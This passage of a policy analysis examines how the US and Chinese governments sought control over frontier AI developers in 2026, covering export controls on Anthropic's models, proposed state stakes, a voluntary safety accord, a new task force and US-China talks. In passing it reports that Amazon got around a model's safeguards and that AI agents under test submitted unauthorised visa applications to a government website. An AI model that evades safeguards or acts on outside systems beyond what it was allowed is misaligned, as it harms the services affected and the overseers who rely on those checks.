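In this case the race was an argument against state control, whereas most predictions of state control assume that a race pushes governments to take charge. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a takeover becomes less attractive as the loss from delay grows. The administration kept the chance to examine models early but shortened the part of the plan that might have delayed them.

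But the callers' argument is weaker than it sounds, because a 90-day government review before each release would be a serious handicap in a race for customers and a smaller one in a race to automate AI research. If American companies were six months ahead of Chinese ones, the wait would use up about half of their lead in public models. It would use up much less of their lead in research, because a company can keep using a new model internally during the review. The delay would still postpone customer feedback and the sales that help pay for chips.

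The callers also had a direct interest in the outcome. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that develop AI, and the review could have delayed their products whether or not China was catching up. We can't tell from this episode whether Trump changed his mind because he feared losing to China or because influential businessmen asked him to.

"Voluntary" may also understate the pressure on companies. The Cairo Review cites reports that several AI executives now think officials expect early access to new models and regular consultation before big launches. A company that needs export permits, electricity and government contracts has good reasons to cooperate. If every leading developer submits its models, the government will know almost as much as it would under a compulsory system, but will have no legal power to stop a release.

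On 5 June, Trump signed a directive to get the most advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers and ensure that they use it responsibly. Military demand is the obvious explanation for the directive, which treats the government mainly as a user of commercial AI. Around the same time, reports appeared that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The government was therefore relying on Anthropic for intelligence work while defending its ban on the company in court.

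### Two weeks without Claude Fable 5

The government soon showed that it could block a model without a licensing system. In mid-June, about two weeks after Trump signed the voluntary order, it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that the export control order invoked "national security authorities" and applied even to foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, presumably because it couldn't quickly tell which of them were American.

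*White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the restriction followed a warning from Amazon, which had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the methods were simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models. On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls four days later, after what Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described as two weeks of work to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

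Of all the American measures, this one came closest to giving the government the power to grant or refuse permission. The administration had just declined to create a licensing system for AI, but for two weeks it ran something very similar for a single company. It used export law to do this, but Americans also lost access to a product.

A safety concern is the most natural explanation for the order, which followed a specific warning and ended after talks about safeguards. That concern overlaps with fear of foreign rivals, because officials worried about who might use the model for cyberattacks. But the government published no evidence, and if other models really had the same weakness, it is odd that only Anthropic received an order. Resentment over the Pentagon dispute might explain that. However, Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, so its account does not settle the matter.

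Competition with China also gave the government a reason to end the restriction. According to IBTimes UK, investors and technology executives complained that the restriction gave Chinese open-source developers a chance to catch up. We don't know how much these complaints influenced the decision. Worries about foreign rivals were therefore a reason both to block the model and to release it within a single month.

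The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners. OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the "long-term default".

Amazon's role is notable because it distributes Claude through its cloud business. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies could become informal regulators of AI, since they host the models and are well placed to notice problems. It predicts that improvised decisions like this one will create pressure for a formal review process.

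### Proposals for public ownership

On the day he signed the military directive, Trump told reporters that officials would explore ways for the American public to own part of the AI companies, according to Buntz. Reuters, citing the news site NOTUS, reported that senior officials had already held early talks with companies about buying shares. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) describes Trump's argument that a government stake would make Americans rich.

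Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a more radical plan, the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Sanders argues that AI draws on the collective knowledge of humanity, so everyone should benefit from the wealth it creates. Depending on how the tax worked and whether the shares carried votes, the government could gain a controlling stake in three leading developers. That would be nationalisation under the definition used here, even though the plan's purpose is to share wealth rather than to win a race or prevent a disaster.

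Neither idea had led to a stake in a leading AI developer by late November. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) still described the 5% stake in OpenAI as only a proposal that Sam Altman had discussed.

The government had meanwhile become a shareholder in many other companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals involving shares or options to acquire them, worth about $30 billion in total. At least 16 were in metals, minerals and other natural resources, 14 in computer chips and nine in quantum computing. Some are clearly connected to rivalry with China. For example, the Defense Department invested in Korea Zinc because American and South Korean officials worried that China might restrict supplies of important materials.

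Officials first bought stakes in dozens of companies other than those closest to superintelligence. The deals therefore look more like a general industrial policy that might eventually reach AI developers than an effort mainly to control them. Profits may also have encouraged the policy. The Intel stake cost $8.9 billion, and its value rose as high as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion.

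In November, Trump told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. He also said he was worried about legal problems. One, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, was whether a stake would expose the government to charges of insider trading.

On 23 November, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, allegedly under heavy pressure from the White House, less than two weeks after removing him. Trump said publicly that Huang was essential to keeping the American lead over China. The government owned none of Nvidia, but choosing a chief executive is one of an owner's most important powers. If the pressure was decisive, this was a larger intervention than buying a small stake would have been. It was also informal, so it is easy to miss when counting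 laws and orders.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord, which covers internal safety controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Gan's model, described earlier, predicts the accord won't slow development.

The accord let Trump respond to public concern about AI without passing rules that might slow American companies. The companies could show that they were acting responsibly and perhaps make binding laws less likely. This looks more like ordinary bargaining than a government taking control, although the safety incidents of the summer help explain the timing.

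On 4 October 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the force will consult AI companies, consumers, operators of critical infrastructure and religious organisations. It can recommend new rules but can't impose them, and it has 120 days to report, until the start of February 2027.

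The group's members include people from both sides of the year's disputes. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair, and Hegseth is a member. Sacks, who argued against the 90-day review, is an outside participant, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at its first meeting, the group asked the president's science advisers to study the control of AI models and the risks to cybersecurity, infrastructure and biosecurity.

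The task force is also considering whether to make companies report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards. Clayton argued for this by citing AI agents that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website while Anthropic was testing them, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He said developers are responsible if their products break into websites.

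A compulsory system would restore some of the visibility that Trump gave up when he revoked Biden's order. Of the explanations considered here, safety incidents fit this proposal best, because between January 2025 and October 2026 AI systems became more capable and caused real incidents. Rivalry with China can't easily explain the change, because it was just as much a concern in January 2025. The companies' requests for rules may also have made the proposal politically easier.

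On 5 November the Justice Department launched its own task force to stop foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters from compromising American AI (Engadget, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The task force mostly enforces the law against people who attack or misuse AI, and it gives the government no new power over developers. Engadget also expects the Democratic majorities elected that month to investigate technology companies' dealings with the administration.

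### Arguments over more control

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether a supplier may refuse to sell its product for certain uses. Defenders of the Pentagon's position say that an elected government should decide how the armed forces fight, and that no company should hold a veto. This is a strong principle, and Anthropic accepted it. Amodei wrote in February that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

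In practical terms, an army that builds its operations around a model also needs to know that the model will work when needed, and a restriction that seems reasonable in peacetime could cause a failure in battle. This is a good reason to choose another supplier or test the model thoroughly, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for disagreeing. Lin warned that national security is not a "blank check" for retaliation against critics.

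Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, compares a government that owns shares in companies to a referee who has bought shares in some of the teams. A government that owned part of OpenAI would still have to regulate OpenAI's competitors and buy AI for its own departments, and it could make money by favouring OpenAI. DeHaven also objects that the administration has made its investments without approval from Congress, which had approved the bank rescues of 2008.

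State ownership could also hurt American companies abroad. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicts that nobody would trust an AI company partly owned by the US government, just as Washington distrusts the Chinese company Huawei. Simon Koser, a co-founder of the AI company Tzafon, thinks that European businesses and governments may turn to the French developer Mistral as AI becomes a matter of national security. If they do, American control would encourage other countries to support their own developers, adding competitors to the race.

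Other critics think the government has done too little. Two Democratic members of Congress, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, have questioned whether the Super Intelligence Force can produce lasting protections without legislation. Their criticism is consistent with the objections to the Pentagon's conduct, because a clear law could both give officials more power over dangerous models and make it harder for them to use that power against a company they dislike.

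### How China steers its developers

China has exercised much more control over its AI companies than the United States has, but mostly without owning them. Since 2023, companies have had to register many generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public. This lets officials see what companies plan to release and block what they dislike. The rules don't cover models that a company keeps for its own research, so they restrict public use more than the race to build better AI. Their main purpose seems to be to control information within China.

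China's government also directs companies less formally, through party channels and administrative guidance, according to The Cairo Review. Its latest five-year plan includes government purchases of computing services, evaluation of AI models, and national monitoring and dispatch of computing capacity. If officials eventually decide which developers get that capacity, they will have a powerful way to direct private companies' research.

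Public ownership matters most in the infrastructure that AI developers rely on. The agency that supervises China's largest state companies has pushed them to invest more in computing and to cooperate on open-source AI. Most of the leading developers remain private or nearly so, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the role of private business in the economy. The Cairo Review argues that officials are trying to support these companies without taking them over.

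Travel restrictions are a more direct form of control over people. In early 2025, Chinese officials reportedly advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and some employees of the developer DeepSeek reportedly faced limits on leaving the country. These measures suggest the government saw the researchers' knowledge as a national asset, but they do not amount to a general rule requiring most of a developer's researchers to get permission to travel.

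Chip policy shows that neither government is simply trying to win the race as fast as possible. In 2025, Chinese regulators reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips, which would slow those companies in the short run but help China's own chipmakers. In January 2026, the United States adopted a rule that lets it approve sales of some AI chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds, which Mint puts at around 15–20%. A government that saw China's progress as an immediate threat to its survival would be unlikely to sell it the means to catch up. Washington may believe that the permitted chips are not good enough to matter, or that keeping China dependent on American suppliers is worth the risk, but revenue was clearly also a motive.

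The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved with China's armed forces. In the United States, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies openly use commercial models, and Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency. By this measure, American AI companies are closer to the military than their Chinese competitors, even though China's government has more power over business. The comparison is uncertain because China would be less likely to reveal such work.

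China's motives are also mixed. Its push for domestic chips and computing is consistent with fear of the United States, but its support for private companies suits a desire for economic growth. Registration rules would probably exist even without a race, since the Chinese government regulates other media in similar ways. The clearest sign of a response to the race would be if the government tightened control over the leading developers soon after an American breakthrough, but not over the rest of the technology industry.

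### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The release of Mythos to selected partners in April made a US-China dialogue on AI more urgent, and the two governments put the idea on the agenda of a May summit in Beijing. After another summit in September, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which Beijing confirmed under a different name.

The Cairo Review expected such talks to help manage crises more than limit AI itself. They might produce narrow understandings about cyberattacks, biological threats or misuse by terrorists. A deal to share a defensive version of Mythos with China would be politically very difficult for Washington because it would look like handing technology to a rival. China suspects that American safety standards are a way to hold it back.

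An incident channel is useful even if both countries keep racing, because it reduces the chance that one mistakes an accident for an attack. It doesn't require either country to slow down or admit inspectors. The talks therefore haven't tested whether the two governments would accept a pause that each could verify, so they don't show whether the race is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma.
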